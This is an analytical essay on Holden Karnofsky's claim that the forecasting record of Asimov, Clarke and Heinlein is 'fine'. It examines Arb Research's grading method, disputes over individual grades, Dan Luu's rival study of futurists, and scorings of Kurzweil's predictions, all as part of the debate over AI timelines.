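# Holden Karnofsky's case that past futurists' track record is "fine"

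## What did Karnofsky claim, and whom was he answering?

Futurists try to predict important events, usually decades ahead. They have a poor reputation, which people who doubt forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite as their reason. On 30 June 2022, Holden Karnofsky asked whether futurists deserve that reputation in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He had commissioned Arb Research, a small research firm, to score old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-20th-century science fiction. He concluded that the three had done well enough to remove one common excuse for ignoring forecasts about AI.

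Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, and later Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He was Open Philanthropy's co-CEO when he wrote the essay, which appeared on his blog, Cold Takes.

### The most important century

Most of the forecasts Karnofsky wanted to defend were his own. His "most important century" series, published in 2021, argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important one for humanity. The series roadmap split the hypothesis into two parts. The first is that new technologies will bring about a world this century in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. The second is that whatever replaces them (digital people, AI with goals of its own, or something else) will then build stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. Karnofsky thought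 it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but it mattered to him that people living now could still influence it.

The timing depends on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the human work that goes into scientific and technological progress. In *AI Timelines*, he gave his own probabilities for when such AI would arrive, alongside three other estimates. The first came from a survey of AI researchers. The second came from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy that compares the computation needed to train such a system with biological quantities. The third came from a report on "semi-informative priors", which relies almost entirely on how long and how hard people have tried to build general AI.

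| Estimate | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | more than 10% | about 50% | about two-thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Bio Anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The rows describe slightly different events, since the survey was about human-level machine intelligence and the last report was about artificial general intelligence. Karnofsky relied most on Bio Anchors. He used the much lower figures in the last row to argue that transformative AI this century is not hopelessly unlikely to begin with.

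Transformative AI alone would not make the hypothesis true. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky put at least a 50% chance on the loss of human primacy soon after such AI arrives and, given that loss, at least a 50% chance on the stable galactic civilization. Combined with a two-thirds chance of transformative AI, these estimates give at least a one-third chance of the loss of human primacy and at least a one-sixth chance of both events. Karnofsky put the overall figure at 15–30%, a range that covers both the loss of human primacy alone and the two events together. He was arguing that a chance of this size, with stakes this large, got far too little attention, not that the hypothesis was probably true.

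### Cowen's challenge

In the last days of February 2022, just after Vladimir Putin declared a nuclear alert, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote a short post on the blog Marginal Revolution titled *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* He ranked nuclear war as the greater large-scale risk "by far". Nuclear weapons already work, he argued, but he did not assume that any particular form of technological progress would arrive on any schedule, least of all the exotic kinds. He noted that most of human history had seen no economic growth at all. He then asked "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" and added that an honest answer could not rest on "those who are famous because they got some big things right".

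The condition matters because it is easy to list people who predicted the future successfully. If enough people guess, some will look prescient by luck, and later generations will remember them and forget the rest.

Karnofsky's first reply was an email, which Cowen printed in March as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). In it Karnofsky wrote that expert surveys, the forecasting site Metaculus and many ways of running the Bio Anchors analysis all pointed to transformative AI this century. He did not see how anyone could put the chance much below one in three. That would be within a factor of two of the chance of nuclear war this century, and he thought the average nuclear war was at least ten times less likely than transformative AI to have very long-run effects. Matthew Barnett objected on Twitter that this overstated the agreement, because one Metaculus question had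 a median date after 2100 and one version of the survey question had produced a median of 2138 for the full automation of labor. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets* Karnofsky conceded that some of his wording was loose but kept his conclusion. He answered that other Metaculus questions were more relevant and that only a subset of respondents had seen the version that produced the 2138 median.

None of this addressed Cowen's question about past thinkers, at least in the part of the email that Cowen printed. More models and surveys cannot answer that question, because the doubt applies to all of them. In Karnofsky's later restatement of the objection, a reader may find no particular flaw in an argument about the distant future and still doubt that anyone, themselves included, can say anything meaningful about it. Such a reader might sensibly give up on theories of the future and work on reducing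 suffering today.

In 2021 Karnofsky had already answered doubts this broad. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, he wrote, and a habit of thought that would reliably lead them to deny it is dangerous. That is a fair warning about blanket scepticism, but Cowen's version rests on a factual claim, that people have been bad at predicting the future, and that claim needs evidence.

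### Why the question was still open

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had looked for evidence on long-range forecasting. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reported that he could learn little of value from past forecasts made ten years or more before the date they were about.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964 forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The forecast comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Precise forecasts can be scored only if the right records exist. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but later checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted from age 15.

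Even a clear score can be hard to interpret. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and someone who gets half their predictions right should be judged differently if they were 90% sure than if they were 50% sure. There is usually no baseline either, so anyone can build up a fine record by predicting the obvious. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his forecasting tournaments by giving every question a fixed set of answers. A random guesser would be right half the time on a question with two possible answers and a third of the time on one with three, but there is no such rate for a prediction that some invention will exist in fifty years.

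Muehlhauser also worried about how much a good or bad record would teach. Most past forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy, since nobody seems to have planned to check their work. Few studies could show why some forecasts were better than others, because hardly any used randomized trials or another sound way to isolate causes. It was also unclear how closely past exercises resembled forecasting at Open Philanthropy, whose staff often had training that earlier forecasters lacked but wrote their questions quickly and imprecisely.

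Karnofsky had tried to improve matters by paying for a new study. The study treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen in roughly a given year. This led to odd verdicts, and Open Philanthropy advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the study.

Tetlock's own research came closest to what Muehlhauser wanted, but it mostly covered short horizons. In one project, experts made forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock later said of the project that expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but when Muehlhauser looked at the scores, he found a smaller drop than that description had led him to expect. Most questions in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project ran for one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary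 forecasters did about as well as chance, while the best performers did substantially better, and almost as well as they did four months before closing. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods. Further results from the 25-year project came out only in 2023, after Karnofsky's essay.

### The argument in steps

Karnofsky chose a smaller question that he could answer despite most of these problems. He wanted people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, who had probably given them reasonable thought, and who were not famous for being right. He vaguely remembered the phrase "the Big Three of science fiction", searched for it, and took the three names that came up. He quickly confirmed that they had made relevant predictions, and he said he had not tried the same exercise on anyone else and discarded the results. Arb then scored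 only the writers' nonfiction, although they are famous for their fiction.

The argument that he built on the results runs as follows.

1. Three writers whom nobody picked for their accuracy made many nonobvious predictions, most of them 30 years ahead or more. This is an empirical claim, apart from the word "nonobvious", which is a judgment made in hindsight.
2. A fair share of the predictions came true: a little under half for Asimov and Clarke, about a third for Heinlein. The counts are empirical, although scorers had to interpret loose wording. Calling the share "fair" is a judgment.
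3. So long-range prediction by reasonably thoughtful people is not hopeless. This is an inference from three men to people in general.
4. Forecasts about transformative AI are at least as good as these predictions. This is a judgment, which Karnofsky rests mainly on the greater effort behind the AI forecasts.
5. So the most important century hypothesis deserves serious attention. This is a judgment about how much a fallible forecast should count when the stakes are very high.

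Readers objected to the first step almost at once. When Karnofsky posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Chris-Lons suggested that science fiction may become classic partly because its picture of the future holds up, while writers whose futures came to look silly are no longer considered classics. If so, "Big Three" status would be a mild filter for accuracy. Leaving out the fiction weakens this objection but doesn't eliminate it, since the same person wrote both the fiction and the nonfiction. Another commenter, Bezzi, pointed out that Asimov was a well-known futurologist, not a random clever person who happened to make some predictions. That seems correct, and it also weakens the third step, because Asimov's results may be poor evidence of what an ordinary thoughtful person can do.

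Muehlhauser listed weak incentives among the reasons old forecasts teach so little, but in the fourth step they help Karnofsky's case. Karnofsky thought the three writers were guessing off the cuff, with no probabilities and little reasoning. If such guesses did tolerably well, careful forecasts should do no worse on equally hard questions. A LessWrong commenter called RationalActor doubted that the questions are equally hard, because the prediction that AI will take over scientific research is far bigger and stranger than any in the essay's examples.

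The five steps give no reason to think transformative AI is more likely by any particular date. Karnofsky still relies on his 2021 arguments for that. The three writers' record is only a reason not to dismiss those arguments without examining them.

The results looked "fine" to Karnofsky. He thought the writers as a group were perhaps "mediocre" but not "hopeless" or "clueless", though he allowed that Heinlein might have been guessing blindly. His one-line summary of the essay was that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". He also admitted that there is "no clear quantitative benchmark" to separate a fine record from a bad one. Depending on how hard the predictions were, getting half of them right might be impressive, or it might be no better than listing things that could happen and flipping a coin for each. He asked readers to judge the difficulty for themselves by looking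 at examples, and he could easily imagine others reading the same record differently. Muehlhauser's missing baseline is the same problem, and without a baseline "fine" remains one informed reader's impression.

### Overconfidence and inability

Karnofsky deliberately did not ask Arb to work out how confident the three writers had been. He thinks people tend to conflate the complaint that futurists were overconfident with the complaint that they could not make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He accepts the first complaint but rejects the second.

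Karnofsky's example is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that lists 100 technology forecasts, of which about 45% came true. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) interpreted Kahn and Wiener as expecting 90–95% of them to come true, and called them hugely overconfident. Karnofsky argues that if they had given each forecast a 45% chance, the same results would have shown excellent calibration, meaning that their stated confidence matched the outcomes. He suspects that forecasters of that period had little encouragement to express uncertainty in numbers, and that today's norms are better, at least among people who study forecasting.

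The distinction is sound but limited. A badly calibrated forecaster can learn to state lower probabilities, but training in probability won't help someone who has nothing useful to say about the future. Still, a forecaster's confidence matters to anyone who has to act on the forecast. A planner who believed Kahn and Wiener would have prepared for about fifty inventions that never arrived, and could not have known in advance which ones those would be.

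The idea that transformative AI might arrive this century was already in circulation, and Karnofsky and Cowen disagreed about how likely it was. Karnofsky's own AI forecasts are probabilities, and past predictions made without probabilities can't show whether a forecast like "about 50% by 2060" is well calibrated. He uses them instead to estimate roughly how often bold long-range predictions come true. He writes that the AI forecasts may be like Asimov's, with about a 50% hit rate on hard questions, or like Heinlein's and "basically crap". He thinks that even this degree of uncertainty is enough to take the hypothesis seriously.

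## How were the three writers' predictions scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Karnofsky hired Arb, a young firm that Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech had founded in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Arb*. It worked mainly on forecasting, AI and pandemic preparedness. The project took about eight weeks. In *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance*, Leech (2022) summed up the results as "Maybe doing futurism works fine."

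### How Arb graded a prediction

The team collected 475 digital files of the writers' books, essays and interviews, which they estimated to be about a third of the three men's nonfiction. They found predictions in these files by pattern-matching and by hand, dropped any unrelated to technology, and worked with contractors to grade the hundreds that were left.

Arb graded each prediction as clearly right, clearly wrong or a near miss, a middle grade that covers both ambiguous cases and predictions that almost came true. It also noted whether the prediction was about technology alone, technology and the economy, or technology and culture. Karnofsky considered predictions about technology alone the most relevant and those about culture the least. Arb then recorded the horizon, the number of years between the prediction and the date it was about. Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally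 gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Last came a difficulty rating, on this scale:

1. Common knowledge at the time
2. The accepted view among experts
3. A guess, but in line with existing trends
4. Ahead of the trend, or unusually specific
5. "Prescient", with no existing trend to extrapolate

In its spreadsheet for Clarke, Arb combined these judgments into a single score. The columns imply this formula:

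score = category weight × log₁₀(horizon in years) × (correctness × difficulty ÷ 10)

Each prediction gets a correctness score of 2 if it was right, 1 if it was a near miss and 0 if it was wrong. It also gets a category weight of 1 for technology alone, 0.66 for technology and the economy, and 0.33 for technology and culture.

The first entry in the spreadsheet comes from Clarke's 1986 book *July 20, 2019*. The passage says the military has asked for millions of dollars for robots, and that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values". Arb treated this as a prediction about AI technology, gave it a difficulty of 3 and marked it right. The horizon is 33 years, and the logarithm of 33 is 1.519. The last term is 2 × 3 ÷ 10, or 0.6, so the score is 1 × 1.519 × 0.6 = 0.91.

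Because of the logarithm, doubling the horizon from 30 to 60 years raises the score by only about a fifth. Every wrong prediction scores 0, however foolish it was, so a writer could raise his total by guessing more often. (Arb recorded foolishness in a separate "embarrassment" column, where a failed easy prediction gets a higher figure than a failed hard one.) The score is therefore better for picking out impressive hits than for measuring accuracy. Karnofsky's tables instead count how many predictions were right and wrong.

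### The results

Karnofsky counted predictions with a horizon of 30 years or more, including those whose horizon Arb had filled in. His hit rate leaves out near misses, which count as failures in the last column below. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Near miss | Hit rate | Right, as a share of all three grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
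| Asimov, technology | 11 | 4 | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, technology | 85 | 82 | 29 | 51% | 43% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, technology | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel increasingly a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1950 that the first spacecraft to survey the planets would be unmanned and would not try to land. Arb marked this right, but Karnofsky didn't find it very bold, and he thought many of Clarke's hits amounted to saying that progress would not be too exciting. In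 1960 Clarke imagined huge factories that would use fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century, but nobody has built one.

One of Heinlein's better predictions was that by 2000 people would know a great deal about how the brain works but would not have explained consciousness. His predictions about disease are less impressive. Karnofsky admired one that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, until he found another that cancer, colds and tooth decay would all be conquered, which guaranteed Heinlein one hit and one miss on colds.

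Together, the three writers got 171 of 389 predictions right, or 44%. This leaves out 69 predictions that received Arb's middle grade, which covers both near misses and ambiguous cases. If all 69 count as failures, the score falls to 37%. If each counts as half right, as in Arb's formula, it is 45%. Dan Luu, a software engineer who has graded other futurists himself, argues that near misses should count as failures and only ambiguous cases should be left out, which would give a score between 37% and 44%. The choice of rule matters most for Asimov's technology predictions. Counting the middle grade as failure lowers his score from an impressive 73% to 48%, which is close to everyone else's.

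Clarke made 325 of the 458 predictions (71%), so the pooled hit rate of 44% mostly reflects his record. Weighting the three writers equally lowers it to 41%.

Karnofsky also reported results for a stricter category, which contains only the 25 difficult predictions that were about technology alone and had a definite date. Asimov had five right, one wrong and four near misses; Clarke had six right, five wrong and two near misses; and Heinlein had none right, one wrong and one near miss. Excluding near misses, Asimov's hit rate is 83%, but it would fall to 67% if Arb changed a single hit to a miss. Karnofsky gave two examples of Asimov's failures, but he took the second from the predictions with a difficulty of 3 because this category had only one.

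### Arguments over single grades

Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed because of their criticism. When Karnofsky posted the essay on LessWrong, a commenter called simon challenged three of Heinlein's grades, and the person who had collected Arb's data replied under the name technicalities.

In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik eight years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong because it took Heinlein to mean mass travel. At first simon objected to this reading, but then found the passage in a copy of the book and added a note that the context considerably changed its likely meaning. technicalities also cited the context to defend the grade, noting that the sentence follows a conversation in which a couple talk about living on the Moon when they are old and frail.

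The second dispute was over Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked it right, apparently because of autopilots and an American airborne command post, but simon thought Heinlein meant that computers would actively control the planes. technicalities agreed and changed the grade to a near miss, explaining that Arb had already caught the mistake but fixed it in the wrong version of the data. simon would have called it a miss.

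They never settled the third dispute, over Heinlein's prediction that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). technicalities took this as a promise of cheap commercial trips, which would make it wrong. simon took it to mean that the technology would be ready for anyone willing to fund it. simon admitted that the prediction may have failed even on this reading, because Heinlein wrote in 1965 that people were now paying for it, and nobody has yet traveled to another planet.

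Another reader, Liam Donovan, asked why Asimov would have predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. Arb had misdated the passage, and it then moved the prediction to the list of those that nobody can grade yet. Arb rejected other challenges. A commenter called Jiro thought Asimov deserved partial credit for predicting communication by laser, since fiber optics exist, but technicalities answered that Asimov had meant beams through open air that would replace radio.

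Corrections like these hardly affect the totals. If one of Heinlein's 19 hits becomes a near miss, his hit rate falls by about one percentage point. The larger worry is that other graders might have read hundreds of loosely worded sentences differently. In 1997, Justin Rye went through Heinlein's predictions for 2000 and found them laughably inaccurate. John C. Wright, a science fiction writer, followed Rye's format in *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* and judged them "on the whole, both bold and accurate". A Gizmodo article on Asimov's 1964 predictions suggested that whether people consider them accurate probably depends on whether they are fans.

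### Vague predictions

Luu's main complaint about the grading is that Arb marked many statements right that could hardly have been wrong. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sports too predictable to be interesting. Another was that people "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity. Luu would have left both out, along with predictions that some existing trend would grow or become more important. Luu would also have marked quite a few of the other predictions Arb counted as right wrong on a strict reading.

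Arb's own notes support the complaint. Arb called the passage about values for AI, which scored 0.91, "almost too vague to mean anything". It considered another prediction, that television would remain the greatest source of lowest-common-denominator programming, essentially unfalsifiable, but scored it as a near miss instead of removing it.

Splitting a sentence into several predictions inflates the counts further. *July 20, 2019* contains one sentence about the jobs that the descendants of factory robots would do by 2019. Arb turned it into several predictions and marked four right: undersea explorers, heavy-construction workers, nuclear plant inspectors and crime fighters. It marked "cybernetic companions" wrong. Its evidence for the crime fighters included a news story about the bomb robot that Dallas police used to kill a suspect in 2016. These entries are closer to one prediction than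 to five, because they all depend on robots moving out of factories.

Other grades were harsh. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke wrote that the time would certainly come when surgeons could operate on patients a world away. He gave no date, so Arb filled in 1997 and marked the prediction wrong, commenting that remote surgery was "rare and dodgy". But Clarke predicted only that such surgery would be possible one day, and its rarity so far doesn't make him wrong.

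Other entries may not be forecasts. Arb excluded fiction, but parts of *July 20, 2019* are imagined scenes from the future. One of Clarke's misses comes from a sentence about a character called Halley Archer, who begins "antideath hormone therapy" at 92. Another comes from a comparison between unstable atoms and teenagers in stolen "stratocruisers", which Arb took to be flying cars.

Nobody has regraded the whole set under stricter rules, so it isn't clear how much all this changes the result. As a rough test, suppose that one hit in four was too vague to count and that every miss was a real prediction. The pooled hit rate would fall from 44% to 37%, or to 31% with near misses counted as failures. That would still be a fair number of correct predictions, but it would weaken Karnofsky's description of Asimov and Clarke as right about half the time. Karnofsky didn't agree with every grade himself,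 though he generally felt that the predictions marked right at least looked "impressive and not silly". The LessWrong user technicalities readily accepted that most entries were extremely far from modern forecasting questions, which are worded so that anyone can settle them cleanly.

Jonny Spicer has tried to repeat part of Arb's work with language models. Spicer's *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (2025) announced a plan to automate Arb's method so that many more track records could be checked. Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* described a first test on an article Asimov wrote for the Toronto Star. OpenAI's GPT-4o was too inconsistent, finding anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text, so Spicer switched to OpenAI's o1 to find the predictions.

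Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. Spicer's system matched 10 of them and gave 7 of those the same grade as Arb. Two of the four it missed were about fertility, which the model may not have classified as a technological subject. The other two were about space, and Spicer thought the model had merged them with similar ones.

Agreement in seven out of ten cases is weak support for Arb's grades, because the test covered only one article and Spicer had adjusted the instructions several times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's. The disagreements may be more informative, since the model was generally harsher than Arb, as one would expect from Luu's criticism.

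### Difficulty in hindsight

Karnofsky's favorable view of Asimov depends on how difficult Asimov's predictions were, as well as how accurate. But Arb rated their difficulty decades after he made them, when its graders could easily find out what had happened. The scale's wording also encourages hindsight bias, since people rarely call a prediction "prescient" unless it came true.

The results also look odd, because Asimov was right on 48% of his difficult predictions and 42% of the rest, and Clarke on 58% and 45%. If a high difficulty rating means that a prediction departed from what people expected at the time, difficult predictions should usually fail more often than easy ones. Arb's graders may have rated some predictions as harder because they knew the predictions had come true. The difference could also be chance, since Asimov had only 21 difficult predictions that were clearly right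 or wrong, and Clarke 24.

As expected, Heinlein did worse on difficult predictions. He was right on 1 of 17, compared with 18 of the other 43, or 42%, which was also Asimov's rate on easier predictions. So Heinlein's poor overall record comes almost entirely from his difficult predictions, and the case that Asimov was a much better forecaster depends heavily on difficulty ratings that hindsight may have distorted.

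Even Arb and Karnofsky disagreed about some of the difficulty ratings. In 1964 Clarke predicted that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. Karnofsky chose this as an example from the strictest category while drafting his essay. Arb then lowered its difficulty rating to 3, which removed it from the category, although Karnofsky thought it more impressive than any of Clarke's remaining predictions rated 4.

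Readers have disagreed in the same way about Asimov's 1964 essay on the world of 2014. Karnofsky thought one of its predictions, that people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read books, would have been impressive even in 2004. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* called the future of technology "relatively easy to foresee". A LessWrong commenter suggested a better test, finding out what sceptics said about each prediction when it was made. This would replace a modern grader's guess with evidence from the period, but it would take far longer than eight weeks.

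### The choice of writers

Of the three writers, Clarke is the hardest to describe as famous only for fiction. *Arthur C. Clarke - Prophet of the Space Age*, in NASA's technical reports collection, presents him as an engineer, scientist and futurist as well as a novelist. If he is famous partly because he was right about space, he doesn't fully meet Cowen's condition, and he supplies most of the data. Science fiction readers also disagree about who belongs in the trio, and some would put A. E. van Vogt in Clarke's place.

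This kind of selection probably adds little to Clarke's hit rate directly. Arb graded whatever predictions it found in his nonfiction, including 148 misses, so a few celebrated successes can't account for his 129 hits. Chris-Lons suggested that good predictions help science fiction become classic but was not at all certain of it, and Heinlein became a classic author with one difficult hit in 17.

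Arb's selection of texts may also bias the scores. The team used only the third of the nonfiction that it could get in digital form, which is not a random sample. People may be more likely to reprint and digitize an old essay if its predictions turned out well, and journalists were still writing about Asimov's 1964 essay fifty years later. Grading a random sample of the other two-thirds would show whether the predictions in the easily available texts are more accurate than the rest.

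## Do other records of past forecasts agree?

Even a perfect regrading of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein's predictions would cover only three people. In September 2022, less than three months after Karnofsky's essay appeared, Luu published a study of a different group of futurists, nearly all of whom had done badly.

### Luu's futurists

Luu wanted names that he hadn't picked himself, so he took them from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He left out six people, including Stephen Hawking, mostly because he couldn't find suitable predictions. For five of the remaining eight, an accuracy percentage wouldn't mean much, because their predictions were too vague, too few or too far ahead. The designer Buckminster Fuller, for example, expected people to travel by radio, reasoning that atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. The physicist Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies by about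 2010.

The other three left enough clear predictions to score. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technology to advance ever faster, got 4 of 59 right, or 7%. Patrick Dixon, who writes about trends for business readers, got 8 of 79 right, or 10%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%. That seems to be half a point out of about 17 predictions, since Luu adds that full credit for one half-right prediction would raise it to 6%.

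Luu marked predictions as written, so one false part made the whole prediction wrong. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted only the book-sized computers, so he marked the prediction wrong. Kurzweil also predicted that massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019. Luu marked this wrong because the "and" required both to be in wide use, which is harsh on one of Kurzweil's better guesses about AI. Kaku predicted that by 2020 we would speak to our appliances and they would speak back. Luu thought Kaku had guessed the direction of change well, but took him to mean that everyone would be doing this, and marked it wrong.

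Luu was lenient in other ways. He gave Dixon a point for predicting that software would always have bugs, although Dixon's reason (programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new chips) was mistaken. He also left out statements that something "may" happen instead of counting them as wrong.

Strict grading can't explain the whole gap between these scores and the three writers' 44% under Arb's grades. Luu found that the writers still did significantly better than his futurists when he counted near misses as failures. The harsher recount, which also removed a quarter of their hits, left them at 31%, three times Dixon's score.

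Luu's study therefore weakens the third step of Karnofsky's argument, which generalizes from three men to people in general, more than it weakens the second. The three writers may have got a fair share of their predictions right, but other people who thought about the future for a living did not. But Luu's sample has its own bias. He points out that someone can become a renowned futurist by making hundreds of predictions and advertising the few that come true. A list of famous futurists may include many such people, and their records would be poor evidence of how well a careful person can predict.

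### Does knowing the field help?

Luu's list had no successful predictors, so he added some from memory for comparison. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, published nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the following five to ten years. Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9, or 7 to 8 if a prediction only had to be roughly right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild claims, which gives him an excellent record but seldom involves predicting a big change. He was also lucky at least once. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

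Luu's most impressive examples are memos that Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other Microsoft executives wrote in the 1990s. The memos contain few dates, so he couldn't score them as he had scored the futurists. But the executives saw that the web browser could become a more important platform than any operating system, and worked out how Microsoft might lose control of it.

Luu concludes that the good predictors knew their fields in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the bad ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil's big idea was accelerating growth. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the annual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the worldwide figure came mostly from places that were catching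 up. Kurzweil had rounded up the starting rate and assumed it would accelerate, although the data since 1950 showed steady or slowing growth.

This explanation is plausible, and Luu found that it broadly matched Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*, which he read after doing most of the work. But Luu picked his successful predictors because he remembered them as successful, which is the kind of selection Cowen warned against. Luu's defense is that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. A better test would start with experts whose results nobody yet knew. Some of them would surely fail, as Steve Ballmer did when he said the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share, even though his information was as good as Gates's.

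Asimov doesn't fit the explanation well either. He made predictions about many subjects, yet he scored about as well as Clarke, who wrote largely about space and had the technical background for it. Yegge was also predicting five to ten years ahead, while most of the predictions in Karnofsky's tables were for at least thirty years ahead. Luu answers that his futurists' short-range predictions were nowhere near 50% accurate either. That makes the contrast with Yegge fairer, but it doesn't show that expertise helps with predictions thirty years ahead.

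### Kurzweil's many scores

Kurzweil is the only person whose record both Luu and Karnofsky discuss in any detail. By his own count, he got 127 of 147 predictions (86%) right. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a more independent figure. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reported how volunteers judged the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

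Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a scale from 1 to 5 (true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false). He explained in a companion post that he gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told the volunteers not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt. Nine volunteers gave 531 ratings, about three per statement. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, rated all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the ratings.

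In this group, 42% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". In a second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. The second group had slightly shorter instructions and could choose which statements to rate, but both groups judged essentially the same list. The gap of 12 percentage points in "true" or "weakly true" ratings suggests that the results depend a lot on who is judging.

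Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He thought that even 30% was much better than chance. When a reader asked how to calculate the chance rate, he replied that his comparison was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to establish the rate.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people supplied 3,078 ratings. The results were much worse. About 12% of the ratings were "true", another 12% "weakly true", about 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false". Karnofsky considered both assessments and put Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", calling it "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits".

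Luu objected that these figures are shares of votes, not of predictions. If 12% of the volunteers called every prediction true and the rest called every prediction false, 12% of the votes would be "true" even though most volunteers had rejected every prediction. Karnofsky did blur this difference when he wrote that 52% of the predictions were false, because Armstrong's 52% was a share of the ratings. Luu also complained that volunteers had skipped statements as they pleased. This is a serious problem for the first assessment, which had only three ratings per statement, but a small one for the second, in which 24 of the 34 people rated everything.

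Luu averaged each prediction's ratings to get a verdict, and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". A LessWrong reader then tried other ways of combining the same ratings, and got the same counts whether or not they included nine volunteers who had left substantial gaps.

| A prediction is true if... | Predictions out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| its average rating is below 1.5, so that it rounds to "true" | 3 | 3% |
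| its average rating is below 2, so that it beats "weakly true" | 8 | 8% |
| its median rating is 1, so that at least half the raters chose "true" | 6 | 6% |
| its most common rating is 1, even if most raters chose something else | 14 | 13% |

A prediction that most people accept can fail under the first rule because of a few dissenters, and one that most people reject can pass under the last. For example, the most common rating for Kurzweil's prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but its average was about 2.5 because many volunteers chose "weakly false" or "false". The volunteers probably disagreed about what "widely used" meant, which no rule for combining votes can settle.

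Luu rounds the average rating, which makes both extremes rarer because people who disagree average out near the middle of the scale. His 3% therefore isn't a neutral correction of the 12%. The same rule counts only 32 of the 105 predictions, or 30%, as "false", compared with 52% of the votes. Luu reports the 30% too, but he uses only the 3% when he compares Kurzweil with his other futurists.

Still, under any of the rules, at most 14 of the 105 predictions for 2019 came true, so Karnofsky's kinder verdict has to depend on the earlier set and on credit for boldness. Luu doubts that Kurzweil earned that credit, because the predictions that came true were mostly not the bold ones. In Luu's own sample, the correct predictions included continued economic growth without a global collapse. Armstrong's volunteers gave their best average rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still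 be an issue in 2019, and all five predictions that they unanimously called false were about virtual reality. Armstrong argued, though, that the second-highest-rated prediction, that privacy would remain a major political issue despite near-unbreakable encryption, was far from trivial in 1999.

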